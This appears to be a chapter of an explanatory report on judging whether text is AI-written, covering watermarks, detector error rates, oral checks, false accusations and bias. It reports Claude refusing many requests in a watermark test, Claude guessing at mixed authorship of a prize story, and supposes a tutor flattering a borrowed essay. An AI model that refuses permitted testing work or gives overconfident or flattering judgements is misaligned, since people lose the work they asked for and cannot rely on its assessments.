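Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a related method from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains it with a sentence about the weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices fit the pattern. When Google DeepMind used the method on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings of marked and unmarked text did not differ significantly.

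By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Much of this coverage is recent. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) records that Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November, so an essay that Sonnet 5 wrote in early September probably has no watermark.

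European law is the main reason for the change. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems in the EU to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, with a transition period for older systems. A code of practice on how to do this had about 190 signatories, and Anthropic expects other major developers to add their own watermarks. Signing the code doesn't mean that a particular chatbot already marks its text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a company that builds another company's model into its own branded product may itself count as the provider. That could include a company selling a tutoring chatbot.

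Each provider has its own watermark key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognize text written by ChatGPT or Gemini. In December 2026, Anthropic offered the detector only to selected organizations, including educational ones, so a school might have access when a student it accuses does not. Even a tutoring chatbot that runs on Claude can't detect the watermark by reading an essay, because the key isn't in the model's context.

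Outside checks without the key have not yet confirmed a watermark. Desyatirikov tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, and none detected the watermark that Anthropic says is there. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the result was inconclusive because Claude refused many of the requests, and did so more often in some test conditions than in others.

A detected watermark is good evidence that Claude produced or processed the text, but it doesn't show that Claude was the original author. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark because Claude chose every word. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warned that even cleaning up a human draft could add an AI mark, though that depends on how much Claude changes. Anthropic says that correcting only grammar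 and punctuation may add too few new words for the watermark to be detectable.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay. Another company's model, an unmarked version of Claude or the student's older sibling could have written it, or someone could have rewritten Claude's text. The watermark has little effect on privacy, since it contains nothing that identifies the user, the organization or the conversation.

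### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A chatbot can't remember writing a particular essay, but the company that runs it could look for the essay if it kept the model's outputs. It could search them as follows:

1. Divide every stored output into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words, and build an index of them.
2. Divide the questioned essay in the same way and look for outputs that share many of its sequences.
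3. Compare the closest outputs with the essay in full, and check whether the shared wording was already in the user's own message.

The last step protects a student who only asked for a spelling check and got their own sentences back. A long matching passage that first appeared in the chatbot's reply is much stronger evidence that the student didn't write it. The rest of the conversation might also show whether the student made one request or spent an hour developing the argument, which a watermark can't show.

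Short texts would produce too many accidental matches. Even if an unrelated output had only a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search of ten billion outputs would return about ten false matches. A message such as "ok makes sense" would return far more. The search could also miss paraphrased text, because paraphrasing breaks up the shared sequences. Searching by meaning could find it, but many essays that students wrote themselves on the same assignment would also look similar.

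The search also covers only one company's records, so finding no match would reveal little about who wrote the essay. Anthropic would find nothing in its files if the student had used ChatGPT, a model running on a home computer or a ghostwriter. The files would also lack deleted conversations and those of business customers whose providers agree not to retain data.

A shared index across companies would close some of these gaps, but it would greatly reduce users' privacy. Providers would have to keep private conversations, or searchable traces of them, for longer and let outsiders query them. Anyone with a copy of a private letter could check whether its sender had used a chatbot.

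### Asking the student about the essay

A tutoring chatbot can question a student about an essay without typing logs or watermark keys. It could ask the student to explain a claim, apply the argument to a new case or answer an objection. If the essay argues that the Treaty of Versailles punished Germany without weakening it, the chatbot might ask why France didn't respond when German troops entered the Rhineland, or what evidence would count against the thesis.

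Universities have tried similar questioning in exams. In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe examining 58 engineering students in ten half-hour sessions over two days. Students sat in groups of five or six, drew questions at random, and wrote code on a shared screen while explaining it. They had two minutes for a basic question and three for a harder one. The examiners prepared a hint, a simpler version and a more difficult follow-up for every question. They allowed some supervised AI use, such as help with an error message, but not AI-written code.

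The class average over two exams was about 80%. Barba and Stegner conclude that the format works and that live performance "cannot be faked", but they didn't compare the scores with an independent measure of understanding. The questions were also new, so even a perfect answer was no evidence that the student had written any earlier homework.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an oral exam given to students at New York University. The two instructors had noticed that many students who handed in polished analyses couldn't explain a single decision in them. They had a voice AI question each student about a project the student had submitted and then about a case from the course. Three language models graded the transcript, read each other's assessments and revised their scores.

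| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Examiner's question turns that contained several questions | 31% | 11% |
| Students who found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Students who felt it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

The last three rows come from voluntary surveys that 30 and 32 students answered. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam. After reading each other's assessments, all three models gave identical scores on 74% of the graded items in the first term and 86% in the second. Agreement among models doesn't show that the grades were right, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not yet compared them with blind grading by human experts.

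*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) tested an AI system that gave students oral exams on their own programs. Across 216 submissions, the oral score had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07). It had a moderate correlation with students' overall grade average (0.42). These results are consistent with some students submitting good code they don't understand, but they aren't direct evidence that an AI wrote the code. The oral exam may also reward general academic ability or confident speech, and code quality may be a poor measure of understanding even when students do all the work themselves.

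### Understanding and authorship

A student who wrote an essay can still explain it badly, sometimes because of nerves, which an automated examiner can make worse. The New York system treated five seconds of silence as a possible dropped call and asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking. Extending the limit to 15 seconds didn't solve the problem, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than a typical exam.

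Speaking in a second language adds another difficulty. One international student knew the material but struggled with "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, an ungraded practice run and a text version for students who can't use the voice format. Barba and Stegner first gave extra time discreetly, by continuing to watch a student's work after the shared timer had run out, but one student complained and wanted the extra time shown on a timer.

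Students also forget details of their own work, so someone who wrote an essay a month ago may remember the thesis but not why they chose one example over another. Asking questions soon after submission, while the student can see the essay, reduces this problem. Asking a student to recite exact wording would mostly test memory, and someone who had memorized a borrowed essay might do better than its real author.

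Questions can also fail to catch a student who had a chatbot write the essay, studied it carefully and defended it well. A fluent speaker could also repeat answers that a second AI gives through an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos required students to record themselves with a webcam, but accept that they can't fully prevent live coaching. Follow-up questions are better at exposing a rehearsed script than a helper who hears every question. In a typed chat, a student can paste the tutor's question into another chatbot, so a good written answer is weaker evidence than a good answer in person.

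Suppose that 60% of students who didn't write their essays answer questions about them badly, compared with 15% of students who did (invented figures). Bad answers are then four times as likely from a student who didn't write the essay. If 10% of students didn't write their essays, bad answers raise the probability that a student is one of them from 10% to about 31%, so most students who answered badly would still have written their own essays.

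Oral checks can also collect a lot of personal data. The New York system sent voices and transcripts to the voice company ElevenLabs, and transcripts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for grading. The webcam recordings didn't go to any of these companies. Typed questions in an existing tutoring chat add only the student's answers to the record.

How much authorship matters depends on the purpose of the assignment. If the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the treaty, a good explanation in person may be enough, even if nobody can establish who wrote the essay. But that explanation doesn't show whether the student followed a rule against AI-written prose.

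## From a detector score to a decision

Suppose a teacher runs the student's 400-word essay through a detector and gets "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that such a percentage may be a probability, a rescaled score, or the share of sentences that look AI-written. Pangram's AI score, for example, is the share of a document's text windows that it labels as AI. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) screened papers with Pangram and warned, in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, that a score of 100% doesn't mean AI wrote all of the text.

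The teacher needs the probability that an AI wrote this essay, given that the detector flagged it. That depends on what share of AI essays the detector catches, what share of human essays it wrongly flags, and how common AI essays are.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays. The table shows what happens when a school runs it on 10,000 essays.

| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
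|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 99% |

When 1% of the essays are AI-written, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Lowering that rate to 0.01% removes nearly all the false flags.

Base rates differ widely between settings. In the first six weeks of Turnitin's AI detector, 3.5% of 38 million submissions scored as at least 80% AI-written, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the essays submitted to a master's program in 2025 as AI-written. Detectors produced both figures, so they include the detectors' own mistakes. A school that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them:

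base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-positive rate)

If 1% of essays are AI-written and the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, the detector flags 1.89% of essays. The formula then gives 0.89 ÷ 89, or 1%.

The correction works only if the false-positive rate is accurate for the texts being tested. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. At that rate, only 69% of flags would be correct even if 10% of the essays were AI-written.

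### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university explained that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

The count is hypothetical because Turnitin didn't release the detector until 2023. It assumes that every paper was human-written, which is reasonable for 2022 because ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November. Turnitin also claimed a false-positive rate below 1%, and only for documents it scored as more than 20% AI-written, so 750 was closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

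The estimate gives the number of students at risk but not the share of flags that would be wrong. If 3.5% of the papers had been AI-written and the detector had caught 90% of those, it would have produced about 2,360 correct flags and 720 false ones, so about 23% of the flags would have been wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would have produced about seven false flags.

### What a small test can establish

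If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For the detector with no errors in 495 texts, this gives the earlier figure of 0.6%. The limit is somewhat higher if the detector made errors in the test.

| Test | Human texts | Flagged | True rate could be as high as |
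|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Pangram and GPTZero | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,687 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 on old web pages | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter when AI essays are rare. If 1% of essays are AI-written, about 60% of flags would be right at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and about 97% at 0.03%. To establish a false-positive rate below 0.01%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 independent human texts without a single false flag.

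Epoch AI's limit would rise to 3% if a detector always treated an author's five passages alike, because the test would then contain only 99 independent observations. All these limits apply only to texts like those in the test.

### Many checks on one person

If a chatbot checks every message, an honest user's chance of at least one false flag over *k* independent checks at a false-positive rate of *f* is

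1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For 50 checks per student at a 1% false positive rate, this gives the 39% mentioned earlier, or about 355 of 900 honest students wrongly flagged at least once. At a 0.01% rate, it gives 0.5%, or four or five students.

Checks within one conversation aren't independent, because the messages share a writer, a subject and a register. If something about a student's style sets off the detector once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, the detector flags every message from 1% of honest students and none from the rest. Only that 1% are then falsely flagged, rather than the 39% expected if the checks were independent. But each of them gets 50 flags in 50 messages, and a teacher who counted flags would think the case against them overwhelming.

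Detector errors cluster more in some settings than in others. The admissions study covers applicants who each wrote five essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Pangram labeled 1.6% of the essays "AI" or "mixed", and 7.2% of the applicants had at least one essay with such a label. Independent errors would have affected 7.7% of applicants, so there was little clustering, perhaps because the essays answered different questions. But on the web, Visokay and colleagues found that the open detector's false positives clustered within sites, probably because pages on a site share a template. Fifty messages about one history assignment may be more like pages from one site than like one applicant's five essays, but neither study tested conversations.

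A simple safeguard is to divide the tolerable error rate by the number of checks. To keep a student's total risk at or below 1% over 50 checks, each check needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.02%. This works whether or not the errors are independent. The conference ICML went further and considered all its reviewers together. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by anyone bound by a particular AI policy at 0.01%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would run that risk on every review.

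Using several detectors on one text creates the same problem if any one of them can trigger a flag. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines this kind of screening with 23 detectors. If each detector had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, together they would flag 21% of human-written texts.

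### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios make it easier to combine different kinds of evidence, because each ratio multiplies the odds. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives this as the standard forensic rule. With a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. The flag in the first example has a ratio of 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. It raises the same starting odds to 90 to 9, a probability of 91%, which matches the result from counting essays.

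Now suppose that the essay doesn't match the student's earlier essays and that a less accurate detector also flags it. Each finding has a ratio of 10, but multiplying them to get 100 is correct only if, among honest students, a style mismatch makes a flag no more likely. A parent or editor who tidies an essay can make it less like the student's earlier work and more like AI text. *Style as a Confound* found that professional editing raises the AI scores of human papers on some detectors. The table uses invented percentages to show how much this could matter.

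| Finding | Borrowed essays | Student's own essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mismatch | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Detector flag | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Both, if unrelated | 40% | 0.4% | 100 |
| Both, if editing often causes both | 40% | 3.2% | 12.5 |

The probability that the essay is borrowed is about 92% if the two findings are unrelated, but only about 58% if editing often causes both, which is hardly more than the 53% from one finding alone.

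Programs that combine detectors face the same difficulty. *FIBER* (2026) adds up evidence from Fast-DetectGPT and other detectors as if the detectors were independent, and calls this "a practical approximation". How good the approximation is depends on the detectors. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors judged 91 essays written by people learning English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, at most about three essays would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were. Predictable wording was probably a shared cause of these errors.

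More recent detectors of different kinds can make more independent errors. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Flags from both were therefore much stronger evidence than a flag from one.

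Their misses overlapped more, so two "human" results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The overlap was even larger between Pangram's open and commercial models. On one benchmark, the commercial model missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial model out of their estimate because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

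### A cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first choose a policy cap, the largest share of human writing it is willing to see flagged. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. For a cap of 1%, the institution could score several thousand human texts and set the threshold so that only the highest-scoring 1% would be flagged.

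The caps make the comparison fairer because a score of 0.8 may mean different things on different detectors. The table shows the share of AI passages each detector missed, as a range across four models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 7.5–51.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

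GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. The results for the 0.01% cap are less informative, because one error in 1,992 passages is 0.05%. Pangram and Originality.ai each wrongly flagged one passage, so neither met that cap.

A cap on the false positive rate limits the number of honest people flagged, whatever the base rate, but it doesn't guarantee that a flag is probably right. Suppose a detector catches every AI essay and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, about a third of its flags will be false.

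### When to act

How sure a teacher should be depends on the harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the essay breaks the rules, C_false the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the student is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

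which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The table applies this to three responses. The ratios are illustrative, since we can't calculate how bad an accusation is. The last two columns show how common AI essays must be for a flag alone to justify each response, if the detector catches 90% of them.

| Response | C_false : C_miss | Probability needed | Base rate needed, 1% false positives | Base rate needed, 0.01% false positives |
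|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question about the essay | 1:1 | 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Request for drafts or a meeting | 20:1 | 95% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Formal report | 99:1 | 99% | 52% | 1.1% |

With a base rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the student's flagged essay has a 91% probability of being AI-written. That justifies a gentle question but nothing more serious. Suppose the student then answers questions about the essay badly, which in the earlier invented example was four times as likely for students who hadn't written their essays. The probability rises to about 98%, which is enough to ask for drafts but not to make a formal report. Good answers would instead lower it from 91% to about 82%. Both figures assume that the flag and the answers are unrelated, which may be wrong for a student writing and speaking in a second language.

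Even a nearly perfect detector may not justify action if it measures the wrong thing. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) imagines a conference that wants to reject papers whose authors left the thinking to AI. These make up 40% of submissions, while 20% come from people who had their own ideas but used AI to write them up, and 40% from people who did most of the writing themselves. The detector flags both kinds of AI-written paper, so only two-thirds of flagged papers are ones the conference wants to reject. If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a miss, rejecting a paper is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so here rejecting a flagged paper is no better than accepting it. If the share who used AI only for the writing rises to 25%, that chance falls to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject papers on the flag alone.

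NeurIPS used graded responses for its position papers, which authors had to write substantially themselves. The organizers rejected 77 papers outright because Pangram scored them at 90% or more. They rejected another 79 with scores of at least 80% because of other evidence, such as an author's other rejected submissions. They also rejected 22 with scores of at least 50% whose authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared whether they used it. For 123 papers with scores between 80% and 90%, authors could still submit a version history to show that they had followed the rules.

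Accepting a lower score when there is other evidence follows the same logic as multiplying likelihood ratios. But if an author's other paper was rejected because of its Pangram score, that rejection isn't fully independent evidence. An author whose natural style gets high Pangram scores could have had both papers rejected for the same reason.

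## False accusations and how an assistant should raise doubt

NeurIPS let some authors respond to a high Pangram score by providing a version history. In several other disputes, people acted on a score and only then looked into how the text was written.

### Three student cases

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support program had helped him with it. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI. Marber (2026), the judge who later heard the case, writes in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the report cited a Turnitin score of 100%. According to the professor, Newby said that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not produced the essay. The score could be correct and Newby honest if Grammarly had reworded his sentences,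 but Marber mentions no record of what it changed.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. Those scores were also weak evidence, because a detector that misses a lot of AI text gives low scores to AI essays too. The university found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then e-mailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby write back to say AI had not written the essay. The officer who had issued the finding also handled the appeal and rejected it.

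In January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The professor's e-mail had undermined the accusation, the university had ignored the two other detector results and denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and an appeal to the same officer was not meaningful. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of grading. Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is.

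A University of Michigan student has sued over a similar accusation. The university put her on probation for unauthorized use of AI in course papers and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She argues that traits in her writing related to her disabilities, including generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, could be mistaken for signs of AI use. In July 2026, a federal judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, according to law professor Eugene Volokh's blog at Reason. The ruling did not address whether the accusation was correct.

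Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails* that a student at the University of Houston–Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, then successfully appealed.

### Literary prizes

In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI for "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes a test of all the winning stories since 2012, in which Pangram detected at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers.

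The magazine *Granta* had published the winners for years but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), described asking Claude whether AI had generated Nazir's story. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also suggested that a few oddly specific passages might be a human core that AI had expanded. Rausing acknowledged that such a critique might reflect AI bias.

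Claude answered more carefully than ChatGPT did when it responded to the Texas instructor in 2023, but Claude had only the finished text to go on. It was guessing when it suggested that a person wrote certain passages and AI built the rest around them. In tests by Desai and colleagues, most of Claude Fable 5.2's errors were on this kind of mixed text.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated without AI tools because of concerns about consent and artistic ownership. Its director-general, Farook, writes in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation interviewed the regional winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the stories. Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June (*Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, Scroll.in, 2026). *Granta* has stopped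 publishing the winners.

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in October. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes the month-long investigation that followed. The organizers interviewed those involved, examined drafts and timestamps, established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand.

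*The Atlantic* defended its article partly by pointing out that Pangram had labelled all 25 previous winners human. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written story in ten would still clear all 25 about 7% of the time, and some of the older stories may have been in Pangram's training data as examples of human writing. Pangram's much larger tests are better evidence and a good reason to investigate a flag. But the organizers could examine how Kundizeza's story developed, which Pangram couldn't, so their conclusion deserves more weight than the score.

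Kundizeza also objected to comparisons with his earlier work. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) quotes his statement that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template" and may improve a great deal in five years. This objection is fair when authorship verification relies on known writing that is old or in another genre.

Other accusations have gone against the writer. The organizers of the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, although Orélien denied using AI. Dartmouth College's provost resigned in October 2026 after a detector flagged his writing. A faculty committee found that he had used AI to alter it meaningfully and had not been forthcoming (Williams, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*).

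We can't use these cases to estimate how often detectors are wrong, because accusations mostly reach the news when someone prominent is involved or the accused person fights back. Cases where a student quietly admits using ChatGPT are rarely reported.

### Who gets flagged

NPR notes that all the writers in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and the chair of the Caine Prize called the pattern racism. Bias could affect both whose work gets tested and how the detector classifies it. The 25 earlier Caine winners are some evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely flag African literary writing, but they aren't evidence about how people choose whose work to test.

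People, too, may suspect some groups more than others. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones.

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 essays by English learners, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Schnell notes that 89 of the learners' essays were flagged by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the learners' essays, making the wording less predictable, the average rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human. Simplifying the American essays made detectors flag them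 more often, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

The two groups also differed in age and assignment. *Style as a Confound* points out that higher scores for non-native writing may reflect subject matter or the conventions of a field instead of language proficiency.

People still cite the 2023 result as if it described current detectors. Kejera's article does this, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) uses the result to support a general claim that detectors disproportionately misclassify non-native speakers.

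A newer study, *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite. In Liang and colleagues' English essays, non-native writers' text was more predictable than native writers' text, with an average log-perplexity of 2.50 against 2.99. In Czech it was less predictable, at 3.48 against 3.19. A limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict, while grammatical errors make it harder, and in Czech the errors had the larger effect.

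Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of the three types of detector they tested. The simplest, a word-counting classifier, flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren, which was not a statistically significant difference. It also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, so the kind of text mattered far more than the writer's first language.

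*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) suggests that formal writers may now be at greater risk of being falsely flagged. With detectors set to catch 90% of AI text, the false-positive rate was 8.0% for formal essays by native speakers and 7.1% for academic prose, but only about 0.1% for African American English, mixed Hindi and English, and essays by English learners. NPR reports that most studies have found no false positives from Pangram on non-native English.

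### Dialect and disability

The evidence on dialect is less reassuring. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 pairs of human and AI texts. It reports the share of human texts that each detector classified as human. The false-positive rates in the table are 100% minus those figures.

| Human writing | Desklib | E5-small | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
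| School essays, English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| School essays, other students | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| School essays, students with a disability | 19% | 81% | 35% | 74% |
| School essays, students without one | 16% | 63% | 34% | 85% |
| Short texts, African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Short texts, Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| Short texts, Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

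All four detectors flagged English learners more often than other students, though the gap was only two points for Radar. Disability made no consistent difference. Three detectors flagged both dialects much more often than Standard American English. ZipPy avoided false positives on the short texts only because it labelled nearly every text as human, including the AI texts.

No school should use a detector that flags 15% of honest essays, let alone 76%, even if its errors fall evenly. But the dialect results are relevant to a tutoring chatbot because they come from short, informal texts like the student's messages. They conflict with the low rates for dialect in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, but the two studies used different detectors and texts.

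The main evidence on autistic writers comes from Chambers and Kelley, who ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and after adjusting for other features, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums. Forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and this detector was trained on GPT-2's output, so it may behave very differently from a current one.

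Detectors' bias against people writing English as a second language has shrunk greatly, and has nearly disappeared in tests of the best detectors. The studies of dialect and disability used open or outdated detectors, so they don't show whether current commercial products are fair to those writers. Short texts are another gap, since Chambers and Kelley note that Turnitin acknowledged a difference between native and non-native writers for texts of fewer than 300 words. The student's essay is above that length, but none of the chat messages are.

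### What a false accusation costs

The formal penalty is often the smaller part of the harm. Adelphi's penalty was a workshop, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby told Newsday, "I was just devastated", and thought his time at the university was over. To contest the accusation in court, the Michigan student must now publicly attach her name to it and to her diagnoses.

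An accusation can be expensive for a professional writer, whether or not it is true. A doctoral student at Southern Methodist University lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of the book (Duke, 2026, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*). Clearing someone's name may not undo the damage. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trust the Pangram score over the investigation.

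Fear of an accusation can change how people write. A student might leave in spelling mistakes or avoid a good phrase because it sounds too polished. In the game that Schumacher and colleagues ran, students voted out classmates who used correct grammar, which would encourage this kind of writing. It would be a bad lesson for a writing tutor to teach, and it might not protect students from suspicion, because simpler wording made human essays more likely to be flagged in the 2023 experiment.

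People may also start to monitor themselves. Drafts and timestamps helped to clear Nazir and Kundizeza, so a cautious student may record every writing session and run each essay through a detector before submitting it. Such students treat ordinary homework as evidence they might need if accused. This protects those who write in software that keeps a history, but does little for those who draft on paper, dictate or delete old versions.

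Trust between the student and the tutor can also suffer. A student who expects suspicion may stop showing the tutor unfinished work or asking for help.

### Privacy and anonymity

Checking authorship can also harm people who haven't been accused. Kejera objects that someone put all the Commonwealth winners' stories through Pangram without the writers' express permission. A tutoring chatbot that sent a student's essay to an outside detector would raise the same problem, and the essay might contain family details that the student meant only for the teacher.

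Identifying a writer by style carries a greater risk. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote more than half of the anonymous peer reviews that Desai and colleagues gave it. Suppose a manager pastes an anonymous complaint into a chatbot, along with e-mails from six employees, and asks which of them wrote it. The answer could expose a whistleblower to retaliation, or somebody else if it's wrong. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, because the person at risk isn't in the conversation.

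Writing style can reveal private traits as well as identity. Chambers and Kelley describe two studies in which researchers trained models to predict from tweets whether a user was autistic. One team later deleted its models and data because of the potential for harm and because the users had not explicitly agreed to take part. An AI tutor that builds a profile of a student's writing to detect essays the student didn't write could end up storing similar information.

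### What a missed case costs

Honest people are also harmed when nobody notices that a submission isn't the submitter's own work. The Commonwealth prize received more than 7,800 entries, so an AI-written winner would take the award from someone who followed the rules. The same applies to university admissions, where nobody knows how many AI-written essays go unnoticed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* gives no false-negative rate because there is no record of which applicants used AI.

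When a student brings a borrowed essay to an AI tutor, the person harmed most may be that student. Chen and colleagues found that access to AI tools raised homework scores without a significant gain on the next exam. A tutor that praises the essay and corrects its punctuation could make that problem worse, because neither the student nor the teacher would learn that the student can't explain the argument.

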